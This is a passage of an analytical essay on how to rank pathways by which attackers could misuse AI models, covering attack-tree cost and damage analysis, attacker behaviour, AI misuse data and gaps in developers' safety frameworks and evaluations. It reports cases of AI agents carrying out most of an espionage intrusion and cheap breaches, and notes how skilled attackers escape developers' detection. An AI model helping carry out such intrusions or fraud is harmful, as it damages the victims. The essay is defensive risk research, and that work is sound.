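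The return on B also depends on the gang having enough accounts to collect all thirty payments that $60,000 now buys. If it runs short of accounts, it might spend the rest of its money on an intrusion.

### Taking AI away from the best pathway

Suppose the developer removes AI's help from B but not from A or C, and the gang has no other model to use. B's cost per success rises from $2,000 back to $20,000, but the gang can switch to A, where a success costs $8,000. The safeguard has therefore made the gang's cheapest success four times as expensive, not ten times, as an analyst who looked only at B would conclude.

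| AI's help removed from | Gang's cheapest success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000, by B |
| A only | $2,000, by B |
| C only | $2,000, by B |
| B only | $8,000, by A |
| A and B | $10,000, by A |

Protecting A alone achieves nothing, but protecting A once B is safe adds $2,000 to the gang's costs. An analyst therefore can't value each safeguard separately and add up the results.

A gang that cares about profit may not switch to A. With B back at its old cost, A and B each return $2.50 for every dollar spent, while C returns $5. A gang with $60,000 would do best to move to C, so the safeguard would cut the expected harm from its budget by only 17%, from $1.8 million to $1.5 million. A gang with $20,000 can't afford C, so the expected harm from its budget would fall by 90%, from $600,000 to about $60,000, whether it chose A or B. If each success by C cost the victim more than $6 million, the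 safeguard would make the richer gang more harmful than before.

Cremonini and Martini describe a similar problem for companies buying security. Attackers whose profits shrink may go elsewhere, but they may also attack more often or use more sophisticated techniques to compensate. Cremonini and Martini therefore recommend that companies consider the attacker's return when choosing a defence. Their example compares two defences against intrusions that cost a company $1,000 a year. Hardened operating systems cost $300 and are 75% effective, while a detection system costs $100 and is 33% effective. The detection system gives the company a better return on its money, but attackers keep two thirds of their successful intrusions, compared with a quarter under hardening. The example is less persuasive than it looks, because the company could also choose hardening from its own accounts, since hardening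 saves it $450 a year after costs and detection saves about $230.

*Measuring Return on Attack*, a research project at the University of Innsbruck, suggests that defenders should invest until attacks are no longer profitable, but notes that non-rational attackers complicate this. Even when attackers are rational, a developer may not be able to make an attack unprofitable. Pathway B would become unprofitable only if its cost per success rose above $50,000. Removing AI's help would raise that cost only to $20,000, so B would still be profitable, as all three pathways were before the model existed.

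### The trade-off between cost and damage

An analyst can also keep cost and damage separate and compare pathways on both. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, illustrates this with a factory. A cyberattack costs the attacker 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage by stopping production. Forcing a way into the building costs 2 units and does $10,000 of damage. Once inside, the attacker can spend another 3 units to destroy the production robot with a bomb, which brings the total damage to $310,000.

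One attack *dominates* another if it costs no more, does at least as much damage, and is strictly better on one of the two. The cyberattack dominates forcing the door, for example. The attacks that nothing dominates form the trade-off curve, or *Pareto front*:

| Attack | Cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 |
| Cyberattack and forced entry | 3 | $210,000 |
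| Forced entry and bomb | 5 | $310,000 |

The factory's owner can read the curve in either direction. An attacker with 2 units can do at most $200,000 of damage, and one who wants to do $300,000 needs 5 units.

The paper then allows steps to fail. If the cyberattack works 20% of the time, the forced entry 90% and the bomb 40%, the expected damage is $40,000 from the cyberattack and about $117,000 from the forced entry and bomb. (The paper prints 112 instead of 117, apparently because it swaps two outcomes.) Attempting all three costs 6 units and raises the expected damage to about $143,000, because the attacker has a second way to stop production if the first fails. If every step were certain to work, attempting all three would be a waste. The calculation assumes the attacker pays for everything in advance and tries each step once, so it fits a bombing better than a fraud campaign.

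The fairest way to compare the gang's pathways is by cost per success and damage per success. Before AI, A cost $10,000 and did $25,000 of damage, B cost $20,000 and did $60,000, and C cost $600,000 and did $5 million. Each more expensive pathway also did more damage, so all three were on the curve. With AI, A costs $8,000 and B costs $2,000, and each does the same damage as before. B now dominates A because it costs less and does more damage. C stays on the curve because nothing else does as much damage.

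An analyst should still keep pathway A on the list, because it returns to the curve once AI no longer helps with pathway B. Pathway A may also take less skill than B, and cost and damage don't measure skill.

In a large tree, the curve can also show which steps matter to attackers with very different budgets. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* applies the method to a wireless network that tracks giant pandas in a Chinese reserve, where an attacker can combine 22 basic steps in about four million ways. When the model allows steps to fail, only 31 of these attacks are on the curve, and all of them include an insider leaking the pandas' location. The reserve could therefore start by guarding against that leak, whatever the attacker's budget.

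### Finding where the order flips

The gang's figures look precise, but a real analyst would be unsure of most of them. One way to test the ranking is to change a single input until a different pathway comes first. B's success rate is a good candidate, because people may become more suspicious of tailored messages once AI has made them common. The best guess is 2%. Holding everything else fixed, B loses first place at these points:

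| Rule | B loses first place if its success rate falls below | New first place |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from $60,000 | 1.67% | C |
| Cost per success | 0.5% | A |
| Return on $60,000 | 0.4% | C |

B's lead in expected harm disappears if the estimate is too high by a fifth, but its lead in cost per success holds unless the estimate is at least four times too high. The analyst could therefore be fairly confident that B costs less per success than A, but should treat B and C as tied for harm.

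Leaving out a cost can distort the ranking more than misjudging one. Suppose each attempt at B also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an arrest that would cost the gang $500,000. This adds an expected $500 to the cost of every attempt, with or without AI. AI then cuts B's cost per success by 40% instead of 90%, from $45,000 to $27,000, and A is once again cheaper than B unless it carries a similar risk.

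### A published ranking of ten cyber pathways

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used expected harm to compare ten kinds of cybercrime. They took an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide damage without AI and divided it among the ten. Then they estimated the harm that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if it were publicly available. Six of the ten show how much the order depends on the measure:

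| Pathway | Harm per success | Yearly harm without AI | Yearly harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by phishing | $10,000 | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $250,000 | $85 billion | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | $4 million | $100 billion | $12 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller companies | $550,000 | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
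| Disrupting critical infrastructure | $3 billion | $18 billion | About $0.01 billion |
| Strategic national-scale compromise | $10 billion | $12 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

National-scale compromise does by far the most harm per success but ranks last for added harm, while phishing does the least harm per success and ranks first. Anterola and colleagues warn that this isn't an independent finding, because they chose the figures for each pathway so that the ten would add up to $500 billion. They call the dominance of high-volume pathways a modelling choice. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence for worrying about cheap, common attacks than it appears to be.

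The sensitivity analysis replaces the $500 billion with $100 billion and then with $1 trillion, which puts the total harm added by AI at $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion respectively. This can't test the ranking, because every pathway's harm rises or falls in the same proportion. To see whether the order is stable, an analyst has to change something that affects some pathways more than others.

The success rate of ransomware against large companies is one such input. Anterola and colleagues use 60%, because Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts on UK AISI's simulated network. Multiplying the success rates they list for each phase of the attack gives 8.4%, and they describe the gap as an open question. With the lower figure, the harm added through this pathway falls from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion, and the pathway drops from third place to sixth.

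The top of the ranking is just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues apply the improved success rates only to the extra attempts that AI causes. If existing attackers also used AI and reached the same rates, ransomware against smaller companies would move from fourth place to first, with about $36 billion of added harm. Phishing would follow with $35 billion, ransomware against large companies with $32 billion and email fraud with $30 billion. These gaps are too small to be a basis for deciding what to test first.

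The ranking also depends on who can access the model. Anterola and colleagues assume that if a developer gave access only to vetted customers, low-skilled attackers would rarely get through the checks, while more capable ones would succeed more often. Applying their figures to each pathway puts ransomware against large companies first and phishing fifth. They cite no evidence for these figures, which they describe as targets for auditors to check, but a developer considering several ways to release a model still needs a separate ranking for each.

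### Ranges and tiers

A strict ranking doesn't show whether two pathways differ tenfold or are too close to call. The simplest improvement is to publish a range for each pathway. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) provides a way to do calculations on an attack tree whose leaves have uncertain values instead of single numbers. In the paper's example, a bank robber can break in, which takes 5 minutes, or sneak in, which takes 30, and then needs 60 minutes to open the vault, so the fastest robbery takes 65 minutes.

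Now suppose breaking in could take 5 to 40 minutes and sneaking in 20 to 35. The fastest robbery then takes between 65 and 95 minutes. The upper limit is 95 rather than 100 because a robber can sneak in if breaking in would take too long. Having alternatives reduces uncertainty about the attacker's best result, but the range doesn't show which route he will take. The method is also limited in practice because Dang and colleagues' algorithm doesn't cover trees in which branches share a step, such as getting access to an AI model.

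Sometimes a wide range is enough to make a decision. Jürgenson and Willemson give an example in which spies want a company's secrets, using ranges that experts are 90% confident about. The resulting range for the spies' outcome is wide but entirely above zero, so the attack is probably profitable and the company should act. Their method is less helpful for close comparisons, because at an OR node it keeps only the branch with the higher midpoint and drops any alternative that is almost as good.

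Tiers avoid this by grouping pathways that the evidence can't separate. Suppose the success rate with AI could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.2% for A, 0.3% to 4% for B and 5% to 30% for C. The cost per success then ranges from $4,000 to $16,000 for A, $1,000 to about $13,000 for B and $100,000 to $600,000 for C. The ranges for A and B overlap, so they belong in one tier, with C in a lower one.

Overlapping cost ranges can make the order look less certain than it is. If better email filters halved the success rates of both A and B, both costs would double and their order wouldn't change. An analyst can account for this by simulating the costs, drawing each shared input once per run, and reporting how often B is cheaper than A. A result such as "B is cheaper in 85% of runs" is more informative than a strict order or a pair of overlapping ranges.

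Setting the boundaries between tiers still takes some judgement. A's range might overlap with B's, and B's with that of a fourth pathway, even though A and the fourth are clearly different. Fixed boundaries at $1,000, $10,000 and so on avoid that problem, but they can separate two pathways that cost $9,900 and $10,100. Publishing the ranges next to the tiers lets readers spot such cases.

I would make a separate set of tiers for each rule and start with the pathway that is in the top tier most often. For the gang, that is B, which shares the top tier with A for cost per success and with C for expected harm. B also has the highest return unless its success rate is near the bottom of its range. The evaluator can begin testing B without knowing whether the gang cares more about cheap successes or large profits.

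## Checking the ranking against what attackers do

A real fraud gang might not switch to tailored messages as the gang in the ranking example should, even though they are now cheaper. It may not know about the cheaper method, or it may earn enough from the old one. Analysts can use records of past attacks to test the assumption that attackers take the cheapest pathway. The largest records are of computer intrusions, because security companies log millions of attacks.

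### Attackers who put off new work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that *mass attackers* won't necessarily exploit every weakness they can, contrary to what many defenders assume. These attackers go after huge numbers of machines that are each worth little. To use a newly published software flaw, they need a working exploit, which is expensive to develop, while running an exploit they already have costs very little. Allodi and colleagues call them "work-averse" because they won't invest in a new exploit while the old one is still profitable.

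The old exploit loses value as people update their software. In the model, an exploit that works on *M* machines at the start works on *M*e^(−*λt*) of them after time *t*, where *λ* is the rate at which owners fix the flaw. If it starts with 100,000 machines and owners fix half of the remaining ones every six months, 25,000 are left after a year. An exploit for a second flaw in the same version of the software would mostly reach the same machines, so the attacker gains little by paying for it. An exploit for a different version might reach 40,000 new ones. The attacker will wait longer before paying for a new exploit if it is expensive, and less time if it reaches many new machines or earns more from each.

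Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that mass attackers would use one exploit per software version, favour flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to change. They tested this on attacks that the security company Symantec recorded on more than a million computers over up to three years, in data collected in July 2013. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether both used the same flaw. Repeats of the same flaw were the most common kind of pair in all four categories of software. About 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

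Attacks on a second flaw in the same version were usually the rarest, as predicted, though for server software the difference was too small to be meaningful. Allodi and colleagues traced an apparent exception, in Internet Explorer, to a single pair of flaws. The exploit for one was mostly rearranged code from the exploit for the other, so it took almost no work to make.

These results fit a work-averse attacker, but they could also arise because few people can write reliable exploits or because attackers have trouble finding suppliers. Allodi and colleagues couldn't link attacks to individuals, so they can't rule out these explanations. Their statistical model also explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Antivirus software records only the attacks it recognises, so the newest exploits are probably under-represented, which would make attackers look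 more work-averse than they are. Some attackers do keep up, such as criminals who target chip-and-PIN cards, who quickly update their small set of exploits.

Many attackers never develop an exploit of their own. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) describes *commodified* attacks, which an attacker gets ready-made from his surroundings. It also suggests that someone might pass over the cheapest pathway because of a deadline. A spy has to get a secret before it loses its value, so a cheap method that takes a year may be no use to him.

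An analyst ranking pathways for an established gang should ignore what the gang has already spent but count the full cost of setting up anything new. In an invented example, the gang's usual fraud costs $2,000 per success, and a new method would cost $1,500 per success after $40,000 of preparation. Saving $500 on each of 20 successes a year, the gang would take four years to recover the $40,000, so it would probably stay with the old method. If an AI model cut the preparation to $5,000, the gang would break even in six months. A model can therefore change which pathway attackers use without making any single attempt cheaper.

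Another reason to be cautious about the 2013 data is that AI seems to be reducing the cost of making new exploits. In Allodi and colleagues' model, an attacker who can make them at no cost has no need to wait. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, describes VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days. Verizon also found that the chance of seeing a known exploited flaw attacked again falls by about half after 30 days, and after a year is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has exploited. This measure isn't directly comparable with the Symantec one, but it suggests that attackers may now move on sooner.

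### Most known flaws go unused

By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only 1% of the software vulnerabilities published that year, according to VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks them. CyberScoop puts the count at 422 out of more than 40,000. Attackers had plenty of exploit code to choose from, since VulnCheck tracked exploits for over 10,000 of the year's vulnerabilities, although much of the AI-generated code didn't work or was fake.

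The share of vulnerabilities that attackers *ever* exploit is harder to establish. Allodi and colleagues cite earlier studies that found attacks on about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities, or 0.2%. In April 2026, *threatbook* (2026), a personal dashboard, counted 347,296 published vulnerabilities, of which 1,585 (just under 0.5%) were on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. That list is far from complete. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, only 12 of which CISA had listed. The true share is probably above 0.5%, but still small.

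Garrity's figures also cover a period when AI was helping people find many more flaws. The number of vulnerabilities published rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the number newly exploited rose by only 10%, to 495. That is equal to 1.4% of the number published, compared with a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Some of the 495 were published earlier, so the 1.4% is not the share of new vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%.

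These figures will rise because evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a vulnerability is published, so the comparison with late 2023 is less reassuring than it looks. But so far, attacks have not increased in proportion to the much larger number of known flaws, which suggests that most attackers were not limited by a shortage of flaws.

*The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) gives an example that suggests how attackers choose targets. In 2016, two criminals used a script to test leaked passwords and found more than 100,000 that worked. They ranked the organisations they could now get into by the popularity of their websites, and Uber came first. They had time to use only one other set of passwords before they were arrested. Getting into one organisation took about as much effort as getting into another, so they chose by expected payoff, and time limited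 how many they could attack. AI agents can save attackers some of that time, as they did in the October 2026 campaign that cost about $50 a breach.

An analyst therefore shouldn't estimate the number of attacks from the number of flaws a model can find. A model that finds a thousand more flaws may add few attacks if criminals already ignore most of the ones available to them, whereas a model that carries out the attacks for them could add many.

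### Why political attackers are harder to predict

A thief who chooses a poor method earns less money, so he has a reason to look for a better one. Someone who wants to frighten a government may prefer a particular weapon for other reasons.

*Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009), a RAND paper, offers security planners a way to decide which new terrorist threats deserve attention. Planners first set aside *niche threats*, which existing security efforts can handle, and then rank the rest by how likely attackers are to carry them out successfully. *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2023) gives terrorists' use of cruise missiles or drones as an example of a new threat that planners have to assess.

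The niche test is easy to apply to AI misuse. If a company always phones a supplier on a known number before changing the supplier's bank details, that check works equally well against fraudulent requests written by a person or a model. The company needs a separate defence only if AI also gives the gang a way to get around the phone call.

The second step ranks threats by feasibility. An analyst could extend it by asking whether a new method would serve the attacker better than the methods they already have. For a group with guns and explosives, a new weapon needs some advantage, such as greater damage, a lower risk of discovery before the attack, or more publicity. If it has none of these and is harder to use, a group that only wants to cause harm has little reason to switch.

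The evidence on what terrorists choose mostly supports this. Most attacks involve guns or explosives, and nearly all of the forty Western European plots behind Zhang's money tiers cost less than $50,000. But low spending doesn't prove that a group compared its options and picked the cheapest, because it may have had no money for anything else. Few people have attempted the most elaborate weapons. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread aerosolised biological weapons or anthrax. One led to the anthrax letters sent to American media and Congress in 2001, and the other was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult.

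### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum is best known for its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway, but it also had the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered. The programme failed, and Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers move to the cheapest pathway that works.

*Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), is the source of much of what outsiders know about the programme. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the extensive interviews behind the report, including some with members in prison and on death row. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming, and the cult was organised around his authority. In such a group, a programme can survive because the leader believes in it, and members who doubt it may have good reason to keep quiet. The group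 may therefore keep pursuing a pathway at a cost per success that would lead a business to drop it.

Interviews given years later, some by people facing execution, are imperfect evidence of why a group acted as it did. The larger problem is that there are only two cases, too few to tell how many violent groups would choose an elaborate weapon or whether the next one would resemble Aum.

They are still enough to show that such attackers exist, and an analyst could account for them in a ranking by adding a threat actor who is committed to one pathway and will keep trying for years. This actor won't switch if other pathways become cheaper, and making his own more expensive may only slow him down. Help from an AI model on his pathway could matter a great deal, even if every other attacker would consider that pathway a waste of money.

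### What attackers have used AI for

The most detailed public data on AI misuse come from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the activity was routine preparation. Malware development was the most common use, with 560 accounts (67%), while only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for help moving through a network they had already entered. Four tactics used late in an attack, including such movement and data theft, made up 8.7% of everything the researchers recorded.

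Verizon's researchers worked with Anthropic to study how unusual attackers' methods were, using a slightly smaller set of 793 attackers. For each technique, they counted the known pieces of malware that could already perform it. Munera reports that the median technique had 55 such examples, and that under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one or none. Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale up attacks that defenders already know how to detect.

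That conclusion is reasonable for individual techniques, but it is weaker evidence about how attackers combine them. For example, in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, a state-sponsored group set up Claude Code to carry out most of an intrusion, from researching targets to stealing data, with people stepping in only at a few key moments. According to Guru and colleagues, the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. But it used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts used, and it relied on open-source security testing tools.

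The novelty lay in how the AI agent linked the steps, which ATT&CK had no category for at the time. Guru and colleagues could fit all 13,873 of their observations into its existing categories, but those categories did not capture what made the most dangerous attacker different. An analyst who measures novelty by counting rare techniques will miss this kind of change.

The group behind the campaign may have considered cost even though it used an elaborate pathway. A state could have paid skilled people to do the same work, and using an agent may have been cheaper. Guru and colleagues don't estimate what the campaign cost, so the campaign doesn't show whether the group chose the cheapest option.

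Attackers also seem to be using AI more in the later phases of attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) finds that between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI to identify accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of that increase may come from better detection. Their score measures how concerning a case is, and they say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

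Anthropic selected these accounts because they broke its rules on cyber activity, so they can't show whether criminals use AI more for intrusion or for frauds that involve no hacking, such as the false invoices. Comparing those two pathways would also require records of fraud.

### Who is missing from the data

Anthropic can ban only the attackers it notices, and skilled ones are probably better at avoiding notice. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model for routine attacks and 100 for advanced ones. If the company catches half of the first group and 5% of the second, it will ban 500 routine attackers and 5 advanced ones. The advanced attackers make up 9% of the misuse but only 1% of the bans. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates.)

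Other biases could make the sample overstate how much the typical attacker relies on AI. Guru and colleagues studied only the banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may favour people who used Claude heavily. Four fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Someone who asked a chatbot two questions and did the rest by hand would be less likely to appear in the sample.

A developer also sees only what happens on its own service. A gang that spreads its work over three companies' models might look harmless to each of them, and one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may not appear in any developer's data. If Anthropic's safeguards improve and the number of banned attackers falls, there could be fewer attacks, or more attackers could be using other tools.

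### Using the records to correct a ranking

Breach records are good for correcting figures that describe common attacks. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay. An analyst who assumed that every victim pays would make the gang's expected income about three times too high, and might rank ransomware above more profitable pathways. The records can also show changes in how attackers get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) lists software vulnerabilities as the most common starting point, at 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Stolen passwords, which used to lead, are down to 13%, so a ranking based on the previous year's attacks would put the wrong pathway first.

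When attackers avoid the pathway that ranks first, the analyst should look for a cost or obstacle missing from the estimate before deciding that they are irrational. A gang may lack accounts to receive the money or a partner it can trust, or it may have already paid for another method. If interviews or court records reveal such a factor, the analyst should add it to the estimate. If they don't, attackers may not have discovered the pathway yet, and the analyst should leave it where it is, because moving it down to match past behaviour would remove the warning that a ranking is supposed to give.

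A stricter test is to write down predictions before new data arrive. An analyst who ranks tailored messages first could predict that their share of payment fraud will rise over the next year, and by roughly how much. If the share falls, something in the estimates is probably wrong. Few published rankings include predictions that anyone could check this way.

Attack records are much less useful for checking estimates of rare catastrophes. Suppose a type of attack is equally likely every year. If it hasn't happened in thirty years, we can rule out a yearly chance above about 10% at 95% confidence. But if attackers have had capable AI models for only three of those years, those three years rule out only a yearly chance above about 63%, which is too weak a limit to correct an expert's estimate of 1% or even 20%.

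When nobody has ever completed a pathway, the developer can look for attempts at its early steps. If ten accounts try to get help with those steps, the analyst has some evidence for the number of attempts, which the experts would otherwise have to guess. The analyst still wouldn't know how many of the people behind those accounts could finish.

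## Checking whether evaluations of elaborate catastrophes miss cheaper pathways

Attackers mostly use cheap, familiar methods, while many of the best-known AI evaluations test whether a model can take over an entire network or help a novice with laboratory work. Critics conclude that evaluators are preparing for far-fetched attacks and neglecting ordinary crime. This criticism combines four claims, one each about the harm, the pathway, the tool and the step that evaluators test. Any of them could be true without the others.

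Suppose the owner of the office building hires a security consultant, who spends the whole budget trying to get into the strongroom with an expensive new drill. If the tenants lose far more in stolen laptops each year than the painting is worth, the consultant has tested for the wrong harm. If a thief would sooner pay a guard to carry the painting out, the consultant has chosen the right harm but tested the wrong pathway. If a $60 drill from a hardware shop works just as well, the consultant has tested the wrong tool. If thieves can already open strongrooms but can't find a buyer for a famous painting, the consultant has tested the wrong step.

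### Which harms count

A developer's frontier safety framework should show which dangers the company has promised to watch for. SaferAI compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Nine of them covered between two and four areas of risk, usually chosen from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most gave no reason for leaving other risks out. They also differed in how they described the harm they wanted to prevent:

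| Developer | Harm described in its framework | Would a wave of small frauds count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Only if the total were enormous |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | No |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition | Unclear |
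| Meta | A list of outcomes, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams | Yes |

Criminals could steal $50 billion through scams without reaching xAI's threshold, because its definition doesn't cover that kind of harm. OpenAI's definition could include fraud if the company added up a very large number of small losses.

OpenAI and Meta both publish criteria for choosing which risks to cover, and one is that the harm should be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Banks can sometimes recover a stolen payment, so this criterion might seem to rule fraud out, but Meta included it anyway. Neither company explains why the risks it left out fail the criteria. (SaferAI finished its assessment before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and before OpenAI began rewriting its own that summer, so some details will have changed.)

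*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that the EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

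This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little, because California could fine a company that adds fraud to its framework and then breaks the resulting commitments. Companies will also tend to direct staff and money to addressing the harms their frameworks list. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments may expose companies to legal liability, but considers this part of a framework's purpose.

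A framework records promises, and a company's tests may be broader or narrower. For an actual programme of tests, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, describe the work of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. It covers seven areas. Strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication mainly concern what models might do on their own. The other four are closer to misuse:

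| Area | What the laboratory tests |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and autonomous attacks on simulated systems |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, and finding errors in biological protocols |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Whether a model can shift the opinion of a person or of another model |
| Collusion | Whether several agents can work together to obtain money or information illegally, for example by impersonating someone |

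The collusion test comes closest to covering fraud, but it was not among the five areas that the laboratory updated in February 2026. A fraudster also doesn't need several agents to conspire, because a single agent could send a thousand false invoices.

So the claim about harms is largely right about the frameworks. It is weaker as a claim about everything developers do, because a company may also test for fraud when it enforces its ordinary rules on how customers use a model. SaferAI acknowledges that companies may do more internally than they publish. But most of them have not publicly committed to treating fraud as a reason to hold back a model.

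### Whether evaluators chose the right pathway

Outsiders can check whether a developer tests the most likely pathway to a harm only if the developer publishes the pathways it has identified. SaferAI therefore scored each developer's framework on *risk modelling*, which means tracing how a danger could lead to harm.

SaferAI's full assessment has 65 criteria. It gives each framework a mark on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. A mark of 25% means the company has partly addressed the point with few details, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. A company that writes "we may" scores lower than one that writes "we will". SaferAI then averages the marks, giving more weight to the criteria it considers more important. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 marks for consistency.

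Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or chains of cause and effect, and the most detailed was xAI's five-step account of how someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. No company gave a probability or a severity for its scenarios. All twelve scored 10% or less on having a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, which they would need to find a cheap pathway they had overlooked.

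These scores measure what each company has written in one document. SaferAI did not count research papers, so Google DeepMind is among the ten lower scorers even though its researchers estimated the cost of each phase of thirteen real attacks. The criteria come from a risk-management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment, so a low score may partly reflect a different approach to managing risk. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third overall, write its framework.

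In one of Meta's published scenarios, an AI system breaks into a company's network and carries the attack through to a goal such as a ransom, either for much less than the same service costs on the black market or in a short time. The comparison with black-market prices is valuable because it measures the model against what an attacker could already buy.

The choice of target is less helpful. Meta describes a network that follows best security practice, with every update installed and more than a password needed to log in. An extortionist who doesn't care whom he robs would look for a company that had neglected its updates. The hacker whose AI agents broke into more than 100 companies for about $50 each used types of weakness that specialists had known about for years. A model that could take over such a network would certainly be dangerous, but one that failed could still make it much cheaper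 to rob badly protected companies, and a test built only on this scenario would not reveal that.

Most developers have not published enough for outsiders to compare the pathway they test with the alternatives, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the claim about pathways is true.

### Whether the newest model is the right tool to test

Developers test the model they are about to release, but a criminal may prefer an older model, one he can run at home, or no AI at all. To notice this, developers have to monitor what happens outside the company, and few commit to doing so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes such as what threat actors can do or how much cheaper it has become to get dangerous help from a model. Google DeepMind scored 50%, and Meta scored 25% for recognising that money may become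 less of a barrier to misuse.

The omission is a problem for companies that want to judge their own risk by comparison with their rivals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both contained clauses allowing such comparisons when SaferAI assessed them. Anthropic's clause let it relax its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. Anthropic would need to know what the competitor's model could do before relying on that clause.

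The claim is less fair to research institutes. Liu and colleagues selected thirteen models from eleven developers, and seven of the thirteen were open-weight. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests open-weight models. Liu and colleagues point out that by late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of all usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. That figure covers customers in general, and criminals may differ because they have an extra reason to avoid a company that could ban them.

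A developer has good reason to test its new model first, since that is the only model it controls. But without results for the free alternatives in the baseline, it can't tell whether holding its model back would protect anyone.

### Whether the test measures the right step

This claim has the most direct evidence of the four, because researchers have sometimes tested two steps of the same pathway and found different results. The large gains in novices' written protocols, for example, did not show up clearly in the 153-person laboratory trial.

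Cyber tests can mislead in a similar way. Liu and colleagues use hacking puzzles to measure uplift, but they tested AI agents working alone and did not compare how people performed with and without AI. The agents solved many easy and medium puzzles quickly, failed at those that needed long plans, and seldom recovered after an error. A competent hacker who knows when to abandon a bad idea might help the model recover from errors, so the agents' scores could understate how much the same model would help that hacker.

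Persuasion tests are even further removed from the harm. In one experiment added in 2026, models try to change other models' opinions, and the laboratory scores how far those opinions move. The score shows whether a model can argue, but invoice fraud succeeds only if an employee in an accounts department changes a supplier's bank details and the gang can then collect the money.

CSIS makes a similar point about politics. A model can produce propaganda in any quantity, but it doesn't supply an audience that trusts the source or a platform to reach that audience. A test of how convincing the propaganda is could show a large improvement even if no more people read it.

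An evaluator can also test a relevant step with the wrong people. The CSIS essay describes a study from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The researchers were experts with specially adapted models and a laboratory for screening the results, so the study isn't evidence that a novice could do the same. But a trial that recruited only novices would have missed this capability.

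### What 272 experts expected

None of this settles how evaluators should divide their time between catastrophes and common crime. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent survey on the subject, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this in three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing the others' answers.

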